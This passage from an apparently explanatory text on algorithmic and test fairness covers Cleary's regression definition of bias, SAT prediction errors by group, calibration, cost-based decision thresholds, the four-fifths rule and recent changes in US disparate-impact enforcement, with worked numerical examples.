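If β is zero, the shortfall is α and should be the same in both rows. But it is larger for the better résumés, in line with Bertrand and Mullainathan's finding that employers rewarded quality less in Black applicants. Allowing β to differ from zero does not solve the problem. Solving the four equations gives deserved callback rates of 23 and 25 percent, more than twice what any group received, and a β of −0.19, which is impossible for a probability. This check is rough because it ignores the other features of the résumés and depends entirely on the half-point difference between the two Black rates, which could easily be chance. The estimator in the paper avoids impossible values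 by allowing only valid probabilities.

Quality may not be a suitable extra feature either. Zhang and colleagues reason that employers never saw the label "high quality", so it could not affect how unfairly they behaved. But employers did see what made the résumés better. For example, 92 percent of the high-quality résumés and 3 percent of the others included an e-mail address, and the analysis does not hold this feature constant.

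In simulations, the method predicted the deserved decision better than four alternatives and the observed decision worse than any of them, as expected of a method designed to predict the deserved decision. It was robust to small violations of the assumption that errors go in one direction. When 10 percent of the cases assumed to be error-free contained errors, its 95 percent intervals for the degree of unfairness contained the true value only about 84 to 85 percent of the time.

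For an institution that has recorded decisions but no outcomes, the approach at least makes the assumptions about unfairness explicit, but it does not establish what people deserve. If group b in the hiring trial went to worse schools and so has weaker arithmetic, the resulting rejections count as deserved under the first assumption. Zhang and colleagues allow a decision-maker to relax that assumption by entering an amount of extra support for the disadvantaged group, but the decision-maker has to choose the amount because the data do not determine it.

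## Scores: what tests and models output

An institution needs a number that predicts Y before the outcome is known, whatever it records as Y. Tests and models put this number on different scales. Most tests start from a raw score, the sum of the points for each question, which the test publisher then converts. Suppose the 2,000 applicants in the hiring trial averaged 23 right answers, with a standard deviation of 8. Ines, who had 29 right answers, could then receive any of four scores (the figures are invented).

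| Kind of score | How to calculate it | Ines's score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Number of right answers | 29 |
| Standard score, with mean 500 and standard deviation 100 | 500 + 100 × (29 − 23) / 8 | 575 |
| Percentile | Share of applicants with fewer right answers | 75 |
| Estimated probability | Share who succeed among applicants with 29 right answers | 0.70 |

Testing programs mostly report scores of the first three kinds, and machine-learning models mostly output the fourth. As long as the share who succeed rises with the number of right answers, all four put the applicants in the same order, but a reader can conclude different things from each. A percentile, for example, depends on the comparison group. In the 1980s the US Employment Service reported results on its aptitude test as percentiles within the applicant's own racial group, so applicants of different races with the same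 raw score could receive very different reported scores. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned such adjustments to employment tests.

A score can also be a formula that isn't based on data about outcomes. The body mass index, for example, is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in meters, which is about 22 for someone who weighs 68 kilograms and is 1.76 meters tall. One could treat an index above 30 as a sign of diabetes risk, but *Classification* points out that the index exaggerates the risk for tall people. A better score for this purpose would be the share of people with diabetes at each combination of height and weight.

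### The best possible risk score

That share is an example of the best possible risk score, which is the expected value of Y given X:

r(x) = E[Y | X = x] = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

E stands for the average. Since Y is 0 or 1, its average among people with features x is the share of them with Y = 1. The function works like a lookup table that gives this share for each combination of features.

It is the best score in the sense that no other function of X has a smaller average squared error. Take one row of the table, in which a share p of the people have Y = 1, and give everyone in it the score s. The average squared error in that row is

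p × (1 − s)² + (1 − p) × s² = (s − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on s, and (s − p)² is smallest when s = p. The error that remains, p × (1 − p), comes from differences between people that the features don't record.

Nobody can fill in this table for the hiring test, because forty questions marked right or wrong allow more than a trillion different rows of answers and the trial had only 2,000 applicants. Every practical score is therefore an approximation that treats some rows as alike. Counting right answers reduces the trillion rows to 41. A machine-learning model learns from past data how to group rows or fit a smooth surface through them.

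Even the best possible score is a success rate among people with the same recorded features, not a person's own probability of success. Suppose 100 applicants, including Ines, have 29 right answers, and 70 of them succeed. Of the 40 who have finished an apprenticeship, 36 succeed, as do 34 of the other 60. If the employer records only test answers, Ines's score is 0.70. If it also records apprenticeships, her score is 0.90 if she finished one and 0.57 if she didn't. All three scores are correct for the groups they describe, but Ines herself will either succeed or not.

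In 1966 Guion gave one of the field's earliest definitions of unfair discrimination. He said it occurs when people with equal probabilities of success on the job have unequal probabilities of being hired. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that he recognized that an employer can observe success or failure after hiring, but never the probability. Two employers who record different features could estimate different probabilities for the same two applicants, so both could follow Guion's rule and still treat the pair differently.

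Language models produce scores too. An employer can ask one for a rating, as An and colleagues did in a 2025 experiment where five models scored résumés with random names. A programmer can also ask a model whether the applicant will succeed and use the probability it assigns to "yes" as the next word. Either number may be a poor risk score. André Cruz, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner tested 17 models in 2024 on prediction tasks built from US census data. The probabilities the models assigned to answers contained a lot of information about the outcomes, but models trained to follow instructions were much too confident. Those models did better when asked to state a probability in their reply. Newer models may behave differently, so an employer would have to check the scores against outcomes. An and colleagues had no outcomes, so their experiment could show that a name changed a rating,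 but not whether applicants rated 80 do better work than applicants rated 70.

### Cleary's study

Testing researchers ran this kind of check on the SAT, the US college entrance exam, in the 1960s. In 1963 Kenneth Clark and Lawrence Plotkin reported that Black students who had sought scholarship help to attend integrated colleges performed far better academically than their test scores indicated. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, pointed out that they had complete information only for a highly selected group and counted a grade from a very selective college the same as one from an easier college. She instead compared Black and white students within the same college.

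This was hard to arrange because administrators tended to overestimate how many Black students they had, and a count showed that some campuses had too few to analyze. Cleary settled on a state-supported college in the East with about 5,000 male students, a second eastern college with about 10,000 full-time students, and a college in the Southwest. Most colleges kept no record of race. At the smaller eastern college, two people independently classified students from their identification photographs, and a third judged the cases on which they disagreed. If they still could not agree, Cleary classified the student as white. She then compared the results with a list of Black students from the NAACP, a civil rights organization. Five students whom the judges had classified as Black were not on the list, but she kept that classification after another look at their photographs. She also reclassified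 as Black one student on the list whom the judges had missed. Judges also used photographs at the other eastern college, and Hutchinson and Mitchell mention an admissions office as a further source.

She drew three samples from each college: all the Black students, white students matched to them by curriculum and class, and a random selection of white students. She included the matched sample because grades can differ between courses of study. For each sample she fitted a regression predicting grade average from SAT verbal and mathematics scores. She then tested whether the regressions had the same slopes, meaning that an extra 100 points went with the same rise in grades, and the same intercepts, meaning that no group's line was above another's. Where she could, she repeated the analysis with high school grades or class rank as another predictor.

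Cleary found no significant differences between the regressions at the two eastern colleges. At the southwestern college the regressions differed significantly, but in the opposite direction from Clark and Plotkin's claim, with Black students earning lower grades than the white or the common regression predicted. Kallingal (1970), in *Differential Validities of Selected Variables in the Prediction of College Success*, reports that adding high school record increased this overprediction. One explanation was that grades from mostly Black and mostly white high schools were not comparable.

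Cleary warned that three colleges could not support general conclusions. The samples were also small. The judges identified only 148 Black students at the larger eastern college. If individual grades typically differ from the regression line's predictions by 0.7 of a grade point, the average error for 148 students is uncertain by about 0.1 either way, so Cleary could easily have missed a gap of that size.

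The study's definition of bias stayed influential longer than its findings did. Cleary called a test biased for members of a subgroup if the common regression line, fitted to everyone, consistently predicts criterion scores that are too high or too low for them. She added that "unfair" fits best when the prediction is too low.

Suppose Y is a grade average on a four-point scale and the two groups have these lines:

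Group a: Y = 1.0 + 0.003R

Group b: Y = 0.8 + 0.003R

If the two groups have equal numbers of students at every score, the common line is Y = 0.9 + 0.003R, halfway between the two groups' lines. For students with R = 600 it predicts 2.7, but group a's students with that score average 2.8 and group b's average 2.6. The common line therefore underpredicts group a by 0.1 and overpredicts group b by 0.1 at every score. By Cleary's definition, the test is biased in favor of group b.

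The common line lies closer to the larger group's line, so the prediction error for one group depends partly on the size of the other. If nine out of ten students at each score belong to group a, the prediction at 600 is 2.78. This underpredicts group a by 0.02 and overpredicts group b by 0.18, although neither group's own line has changed.

### Overprediction since the 1960s

Kallingal repeated the comparison at Michigan State University with 224 Black students and a random sample of white students, using the university's own entrance tests. The tests explained 28 percent of the variation in grades in both groups, but the regression line for Black students gave slightly lower predictions. Regression lines have to be compared directly because they can differ even when the tests explain the same share of variation in each group. The sample included only students still enrolled in their second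 year, so it excluded those who had left because of their grades.

In *Test Bias* (1971), Temp extended the comparison to 13 integrated institutions, looking in particular for signs that predictions suited to white students would be too low for Black students. Most later research has found such predictions too high. *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019) lists studies from the 1970s onward in which test scores overpredicted the grades of Black and Hispanic students and underpredicted those of women.

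Their own study covers 223,858 students who entered 171 four-year institutions after graduating from high school in 2017. They fitted a separate regression at each institution and averaged the prediction errors for each group. A positive number in the table means the group's first-year grades were higher than predicted.

| Group | Students | SAT only | High school grades only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
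| Women | 126,778 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Men | 97,080 | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Black | 16,004 | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | 47,175 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Asian | 25,209 | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| White | 122,750 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.03 |

High school grades alone overpredict the college grades of Black and Hispanic students by more than the SAT alone does, and using both predictors does better than using high school grades alone. Whenever the SAT is a predictor, the gap in average prediction error between women and men is larger than the gap between white and Black students, and women's grades are the most underpredicted of any group in the table, so Cleary's word "unfair" applies most clearly to them. With high school grades alone, the gap between white and Black students is larger. Marini and colleagues call the errors minor because, with both predictors, only one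 very small group, Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, had an error above a fifth of a standard deviation. But white students make up more than half of the sample, which keeps the common prediction line close to their own. The gap between the average errors of Black and white students, 0.17 with the SAT only, therefore describes the difference between them better than either group's error alone. The College Board, which runs the SAT, published the study.

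Marini and colleagues also list possible causes, including the quality of earlier schooling, experiences at college and differences in how strictly courses are graded. Measurement error is another, as Robert Linn and Charles Werts pointed out in 1971. Suppose grades depend on ability in the same way in both groups, but group a averages 600 on the test and group b averages 500. Suppose the test's reliability is 0.8, meaning that 80 percent of the variation in scores within each group comes from real differences in ability and the rest from luck on the day. Members of group b who score 600 have, on average, been lucky, and their average ability is 500 + 0.8 × 100 = 580. Members of group a who score 600 have an average ability of 600. If each point of ability adds 0.003 grade points, students in group b who score 600 will average 0.06 grade points less than students in group a with the same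 score. By Cleary's criterion, the test would be biased in favor of group b, even though it measures both groups equally well.

*Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools* examines the role of schooling, using data on students who left New York City's public high schools in 2011 and enrolled at the City University of New York. Among students from the same high school, prediction did not differ by race once the analysis allowed for school characteristics. Overprediction instead varied by school, and was associated with the share of a school's students who were Black or Hispanic. The average prediction error for a racial group can therefore partly reflect the schools its members attended.

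The SAT has since moved from paper to computer. College Board's *SAT Validity*, a list of its studies, describes a pilot in which digital scores predicted college performance as well as paper ones, including in the subgroups examined. But Kallingal's results show that scores can predict equally well without having the same regression line.

The newest large study of overprediction, *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025), analyzed admissions records and transcripts from several of the most selective US colleges. It found that SAT and ACT scores had "no calibration bias", in that they did not underpredict the grades of students from less advantaged backgrounds. According to a summary by the Overdeck Family Foundation, students from different backgrounds with the same scores earned similar grades on average. These colleges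 reject most applicants, and none of these studies could measure the grades that rejected students would have earned there.

### Calibration by group

Machine learning has a stricter version of the same idea in calibration by group, which requires, for every score r and every group a,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r

Calibration by group implies sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | R, which means that the outcome is independent of group among people with the same score. For any score r and any two groups a and b, calibration by group gives P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r and P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b) = r, so the two probabilities are equal. Since Y can only be 0 or 1, the probabilities of Y = 0 are also equal, at 1 − r.

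The converse is almost true. Raw scores such as 29 are not probabilities, so they cannot be calibrated, but they satisfy sufficiency if, at each raw score, the same share of every group succeeds. Replacing each raw score with that share gives a score calibrated by group. If the shares differ between groups, a developer can still fit a separate conversion for each group, but this requires using A.

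Ordinary training often produces calibration by group, even when that isn't a goal. Suppose A is one of the features. Then each row of the ideal lookup table contains members of only one group, and 70 percent of the people in a row with the score 0.7 succeed. If we combine all of group b's rows with that score, 70 percent of the people in them still succeed. The same argument works if the group can be determined from the other features. Training pushes a model's scores toward this table, and Lydia Liu, Max Simchowitz and Moritz Hardt proved in 2019 that, under certain conditions, a model trained only for accuracy will be approximately calibrated by group.

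*Classification* checks this by training a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida. The scores were very close to calibrated for white, Black and Asian people and for men and women. The textbook also examines credit scores from 2003 for 174,047 people, which the Federal Reserve had converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The share of people without a serious delinquency at each score was roughly similar across four racial and ethnic groups, so relabeling the scores would make them roughly calibrated by group.

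The guarantee fails if the model can't distinguish the groups. A row then mixes members of both groups, and its score is an average that may fit neither. This is why the risk scores that leave out sex overestimate women's risk of arrest. It probably also partly explains why the SAT regressions overpredict for some groups while the census model does not. A few test scores and a grade average reveal much less about a student's race than a long list of features would. In the New York data, the differences by race disappeared when the analysis included facts about the high school.

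A model can also be too simple, or have too little data, to fit a small group whose outcomes follow a different pattern. Calibration can also fail when a model is moved to a new place. If 70 percent of applicants with a score of 0.7 succeed at one factory but only 50 percent do at another, where the work is harder, the score is not calibrated at the second factory. It still satisfies sufficiency if the drop is the same in both groups. Even a calibrated score can mislead if its target is a poor measure of what matters, as with the health software that predicted spending.

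Because accurate models often satisfy sufficiency without any extra effort, *Classification* argues that requiring it would not change current practice much. A developer who reports that a model is calibrated by group has ruled out a real fault, but may not have done anything to make the model fairer.

### Whether the test or its use is fair

Cleary defined bias as a property of a test, and Darlington took the same view. Thorndike, Linn and Cole treated fairness as a property of how an institution uses the scores. Thorndike argued in 1971 that groups do not need to share a regression line, because a college can select fairly by using a different line and threshold for each group.

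Hutchinson and Mitchell connect the disagreement to each side's position. Cleary worked for a company that made tests. It could improve the questions, but it could not know exactly who would take the test or how many places a college would have. The other side mostly treated the test as fixed and looked for the best way to use it.

Suppose a college admits students with a predicted grade average of at least 2.7. With the common line in the worked example, everyone needs a score of 600. If the college uses each group's own line instead, its predictions no longer err for either group, although the test itself has not changed. A student in group a now needs 567 and a student in group b needs 633. This removes bias as Cleary defined it, but it requires a higher score from students in group b. Many people would call that unfair, and US law forbids using different cutoffs by race in employment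 tests.

Critics also disagreed about whether the problem was the tests or how institutions used them. In 1969 the newly formed Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests, which it said were used to deny Black people economic opportunities. In 1974 the NAACP demanded a moratorium wherever tests had not been corrected for cultural bias, a correction that better questions might achieve. Supporters of testing replied that alternatives such as interviews would allow more subjective bias.

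Cleary studied the same exam at three colleges and found it biased at one of them, which suggests that bias is not a property of the test alone. A regression line also depends on the test-takers and the criterion, and both differed between the colleges. The machine-learning fairness criteria depend on the population too, because they describe the joint distribution of A, R and Y in one population, not the formula that turns X into R.

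This matters for companies that sell one scoring model to many employers, since they are in much the same position as Cleary's company. New York City's rules on hiring software let an employer that has never used a tool rely on an audit based on other employers' data, so the rates the employer publishes may describe people who never applied to it.

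## Binary decisions: thresholds and selection rates

Ines's score of 0.70 estimates how likely she is to succeed, but the employer still has to decide whether to hire her. Most institutions use a threshold rule, D = 1 if R ≥ t and D = 0 otherwise. The employer in the hiring trial set t at 25 right answers. The test doesn't determine this threshold, so the employer has to justify it by the number of jobs or the value of good and bad hires.

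If jobs are scarce, the employer can hire from the top of the list until it has filled them. About a quarter of the 2,000 applicants scored at least as high as Ines, so she would narrowly get a job if there were 500. With 400 jobs she would not, though her chance of doing the work well is the same.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

Now suppose the employer can hire as many people as it likes. A good hire earns it 1 unit of money, and a bad hire costs it 6. Hiring someone whose probability of success is p then brings in, on average,

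p × 1 − (1 − p) × 6 = 7p − 6

This is positive only if p is above 6/7, or about 0.86. Selecting Ines would lose the employer 1.1 units on average, so it should reject her, even though she would probably succeed. The threshold of 25 is also much too low for this employer. In the trial, that threshold selected 640 people who succeeded and 240 who did not, which would lose this employer 800 units.

If a good hire earns g and a bad one costs c, the threshold is c / (c + g), which is 1/2 when the two amounts are equal. *Classification* uses a ratio of c to g of 6 to 1 for lending, where a default typically costs the lender many times the interest on a good loan.

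Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive a more general formula that also counts what happens to the people an institution rejects:

t = (value of a right rejection + cost of a bad selection) / (the sum of the values of both right decisions and the costs of both wrong ones)

Suppose the employer loses 2 units by rejecting a capable machinist, because a competitor hires her. The threshold falls to 6 / (1 + 6 + 2) = 0.67, and Ines gets the job. The formula works the same way for pretrial detention, where Y = 1 means a new crime and D = 1 means jail. If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of jailing someone, a court should detain defendants whose risk is at least 50 percent. No data set contains that ratio, and people who agree on every defendant's risk can still disagree about whom to jail.

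The derivation assumes that the scores are accurate, that each kind of mistake does the same harm whoever it affects, and that one decision doesn't change the value of another. Corbett-Davies and Goel list cases where these assumptions fail. For example, jailing a parent may do more harm than jailing someone without children, and a college may value a diverse class as well as each student in it.

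### What a yes or no leaves out

Everyone who scores above a threshold gets the same decision. Suppose the employer replaces its test with one that gives each applicant a success probability of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. The scores are calibrated in both groups, and the base rates are still 0.5 and 0.3.

| Score | Group a | Of whom succeed | Group b | Of whom succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
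| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 600 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 300 |

A good hire now earns as much as a bad one costs, so the employer hires everyone with a score of at least 0.5.

| Rate | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| True positive rate | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.77 | 0.60 |

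A given score corresponds to the same success rate in both groups, but being hired does not. Among the people hired, 77 percent of group a succeed and only 60 percent of group b, because most of group a's recruits scored 0.9 and most of group b's scored 0.5. A manager who knew only that someone had been hired could better predict their success by also knowing their group. The same happened with real scores in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), where decisions based on calibrated US credit scores had a positive predictive value of 0.91 for white people and 0.79 for Black people.

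Everyone in the example faced the same standard, yet all four rates differ. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The standard is equal if people at the margin, who only just pass, have the same success probability in both groups, and here that probability is 0.5 in each. The rates average over everyone above or below the threshold, so they also depend on how far each group's members are from it.

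The difference matters when someone uses the rates to look for discrimination. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes imaginary police officers who search blue drivers if the chance of finding something illegal is at least 25 percent, and red drivers if it is at least 30 percent. This treats blue drivers more harshly. But low-risk drivers are easier to recognise in the blue group, so the officers search fewer blue drivers, and a larger share of those searches succeed. The two usual tests, one comparing search rates between groups and the other comparing success rates, both wrongly suggest discrimination against red drivers.

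Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this makes error rates poor measures of fairness. Their evidence comes from COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use, and records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Police there rearrested 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants for violent offenses. With one detention threshold for everyone, the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. The score predicted rearrest about as well for both groups. If one person who was rearrested and one who was not were chosen at random, the rearrested person had the higher score with probability 0.76 among Black defendants and 0.75 among white defendants.

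The researchers made the scores worse by grouping low-risk and high-risk Black defendants together and giving everyone in a group its average score. The false positive rates became equal when the AUC had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing. A court could therefore satisfy an auditor by ignoring information about Black defendants, which would help nobody. This is a good reason not to judge a system by its false positive rates alone. It does not show that the scores were fair, because they predicted arrests, not crimes.

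Sorting scores into a few bands, such as "low", "medium" and "high", loses information in the same way. If a developer uses the same cutoffs for everyone, "high" will usually mean a different average risk in each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a developer can calibrate the bands by using different cutoffs for each group, and so hide discrimination. Some members of one group are then rated "high" and jailed, while equally risky members of the other are rated "medium" and released.

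### When a person makes the decision

In many institutions the score is only advice, so D = 1 if R ≥ t describes a recommendation, and the final decision may differ. Suppose the managers in the trial reject 10 percent of the people the test recommends from group a and 20 percent of those from group b. They hire 450 and 304 people, so group b's selection rate is 68 percent of group a's, compared with 76 percent if they had followed every recommendation. An auditor who examines only the software would miss the managers' effect on this ratio.

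People can also correct a score. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite anecdotal evidence that some judges know this and mentally reduce women's scores. Wisconsin instead uses separate risk tools for women and men, a practice its Supreme Court accepted in 2016.

In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright studied Kentucky, where a 2011 law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could override the default by giving a reason, and they did so more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white ones. In Ben Green and Yiling Chen's online experiment, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), volunteers who saw a risk score raised their own estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. Such results depend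 on the setting, so an institution should record the score, the recommendation and the final decision separately.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

In the trial, the selection rates are 0.50 for group a and 0.38 for group b, so their ratio is 0.76.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978, compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. Under their four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The trial fails the rule, but would pass if the employer hired 20 more people from group b. The two pass rates in *Griggs*, 58 and 6 percent, also fail, with a ratio of 0.10. If a test fails the rule, an employer that follows the Guidelines must show that the test is valid for the job, but the failure does not make the test unlawful.

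The ratio depends on the threshold as well as on the test. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the trial's selection rates imply that the groups' averages are about 0.3 standard deviations apart. If the employer keeps the same test and applicants but lowers the threshold until it hires 90 percent of group a, it hires about 84 percent of group b, a ratio of 0.93. If it instead raises the threshold until it hires 10 percent of group a, it hires about 5.6 percent of group b, a ratio of 0.56.

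The four-fifths rule is unreliable when few people apply. If an employer hires 4 of 8 applicants from group a and 3 of 8 from group b, the employer fails with a ratio of 0.75, but one more hire from group b would make the rates equal. If a test selects half of each group in the long run and 20 people from each group apply, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher falls below 0.8 by chance about 46 percent of the time. With 1,000 from each group, it almost never does. In a very large company, the rule can miss a real gap, because selection rates of 50 and 41 percent pass. Under the Guidelines, agencies may disregard a low ratio that rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and may act on a higher ratio if the difference is statistically significant and matters in practice. Courts often use a significance test as well. In the trial, the gap is more than five times its standard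 error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Calculating a selection rate requires decisions, but a company that sells hiring software may have only scores. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit before an employer uses such software to help choose candidates. For software that gives a score, the auditor finds the sample's median score, then calculates the share of each group that scored above it. The law's impact ratio is that share divided by the highest share of any group.

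With the bell curves above, about 56 percent of group a and 44 percent of group b are above the common median, so the published ratio is 0.78. An employer that hires only the top 8 percent of applicants would have a true ratio of 0.56. The median is a convenient substitute when the threshold is unknown, but it can make a highly selective employer look much better than it is. The law sets no minimum ratio. Few employers publish audits. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Some of the others may not use software the law covers, and employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered.

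### Disparate impact in US law

A neutral requirement that falls more heavily on one protected group has a disparate impact, which can be unlawful without any intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court read this rule into Title VII in *Griggs*, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a gap in selection between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", which usually means evidence on how R relates to Y. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap.

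The statute has not changed, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact principle. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies not to enforce laws against practices with unintended discriminatory effects, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money.

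In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. The office is part of the Justice Department and advises the rest of the government on law. The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven feared a disparate-impact suit because white candidates had done better on a firefighters' promotion exam, so it threw out the results, and then lost a discrimination suit for doing so.

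The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect intentional discrimination. It considers aptitude tests "presumptively job-related" and would require only a rational business purpose from an employer. Under that standard, it would not have mattered that Duke Power had no study relating scores to Y. The disagreement is largely about evidence that scores relate to Y. Under the Guidelines, an employer with good evidence can keep a test that has a large impact, so the pressure to hire by race falls mostly on employers without it. The Office replies that such evidence is too hard to produce, since the Guidelines list 34 items as essential to document in a study comparing scores with job performance.

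Other agencies followed. The Transportation Department dropped its disparate-impact rules the day after the opinion, and the Education Department did the same in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management removed the Guidelines from federal hiring rules effective July 31, though this has little practical effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, as Appel (2026) reported in *FTC pares back disparate impact*.

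The EEOC now prioritizes intentional discrimination, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected that the pending withdrawal of its part of the Guidelines would become final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. The withdrawal would not bind other agencies.

Applicants can still sue, and courts do not have to accept the Justice Department's reading. The opinion does not cover age discrimination, and some states, including California and Illinois, have their own disparate-impact laws. An employer that relies on the opinion could therefore still lose in court, and former agency leaders have called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Selection rates also remain evidence of intentional discrimination. The law firm Ogletree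 points out that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, which plaintiffs can use in both disparate-impact and intentional-discrimination claims.

### Five ways to set a lending threshold

An employer or lender that wants to close a gap in selection rates can change its thresholds. Hardt and colleagues calculated what this would cost a lender, using the Federal Reserve's credit scores from 2003. They counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months as defaulting. They assumed that a lender breaks even at a score where 82 percent of borrowers don't default, which means a default loses about 4.6 times as much as a good loan earns. They found the most profitable thresholds under several rules.

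| Strategy | What the lender does | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Sets a threshold for each racial group at its break-even score | 100% |
| Single threshold | Uses one score for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | Approves the same share of good borrowers in each group | 92.8% |
| Separation | Approves the same share of good borrowers and the same share of bad ones in each group | 80.2% |
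| Independence | Approves the same share of each group | 69.8% |

*Classification* repeats the exercise for the 174,047 people who had both a score and an outcome, with a cost ratio of 6 to 1. It leaves out equal true positive rates and compares the other four strategies. It gives no profit figures because its cost ratio was arbitrary, but it cites the original ranking, which puts a single threshold above separation and separation above independence.

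Part of the ranking follows from the definitions. Maximum profit must rank first because it has no constraint, and separation cannot be more profitable than equal true positive rates because it adds a further requirement. The near-tie between a single threshold and maximum profit is an empirical result from these data. People with the same score repaid at roughly similar rates across groups, so separate thresholds added little profit. The size of the other losses depends on the assumed costs and on how well the score predicts repayment in each group.

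Separation reduces accuracy because it requires groups to have the same true and false positive rates. Each threshold gives a group one pair of these rates, and two groups may have no useful pair in common. The lender then needs two thresholds for each group, approving everyone above the upper one and a random selection of applicants between the two. This discards information until predictions for every group are as poor as those for the group that is hardest to predict.

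Under the maximum-profit strategy, among borrowers who would repay, Asian borrowers were twice as likely as Black borrowers to get a loan. Under the independence strategy, among borrowers who would not repay, the lender approved more than three times as large a share of Black borrowers as of Asian borrowers. A real lender has little choice among the five strategies, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids treating applicants differently by race.

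### Different thresholds for different groups

In the 1980s the US Employment Service reported aptitude test results as percentiles within each racial group, a practice known as race-norming, which in effect applied different thresholds to different groups. With the bell curves above, an applicant with 29 right answers would be at about the 71st percentile in group a and the 80th in group b. An employer that hired applicants above a given percentile would take the same share of both groups, as if it had set group b's threshold between two and three right answers lower than group a's.

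*Fairness in Employment Testing*, a 1989 report by a National Research Council committee, recommended that the service keep a form of adjustment. The committee found that because the test predicted job performance only modestly, it led to capable minority workers being turned away more often than capable majority workers. In the three-score example above, the test likewise missed 8 percent of the capable people in group a and 20 percent in group b. Critics said the adjustment was a hidden quota and misled employers about what the scores meant. Congress settled the dispute with the 1991 ban, which covers color, religion, sex and national origin as well as race.

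Hardt and colleagues make a related argument for group thresholds that equalise true positive rates. If a lender predicts badly for a small group, the burden usually falls on good borrowers in that group, who are refused loans. Equal true positive rates shift the burden to the lender, which then has a reason to collect better data. Others support group thresholds for their long-term effects, and Corbett-Davies and Goel, who mostly oppose such thresholds, accept that different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth over time.

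The main objection is that people near the threshold can be treated differently even when they have the same chance of success. In the example, the employer could lower group a's true positive rate to group b's 0.80 by rejecting 120 of the 200 people in group a who scored 0.5, while still hiring everyone in group b with that score. Those 120 people are as likely to succeed as the people hired with the same score. The employer loses nothing by rejecting them, because it only breaks even on people with that score, so the whole burden falls on the rejected applicants.

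Group thresholds can also harm the group they favor. Suppose the right detention threshold in Broward County is a 25 percent risk of violent crime, meaning that society would jail four people to prevent one violent crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that the best way to equalize false positive rates is a threshold of 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white ones. (The 2018 text reverses the two figures, which contradicts its own explanation.) White defendants with risks between 17 and 25 percent would then be jailed, and Black defendants with risks between 25 and 31 percent would be released. If the victims of those released mostly live nearby, the additional crime would mostly harm Black neighborhoods. The calculation depends on the 25 percent figure and the arrest data, and it leaves out the effects of detention itself on a neighborhood.

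Lending has a similar problem. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), which uses the same credit data, a repaid loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Equal selection rates led to too much lending when a default cost the lender four times what a good loan earned. At ten times, no strategy led to too much lending, because the lender was so cautious that even a lower threshold reached only people likely to repay.

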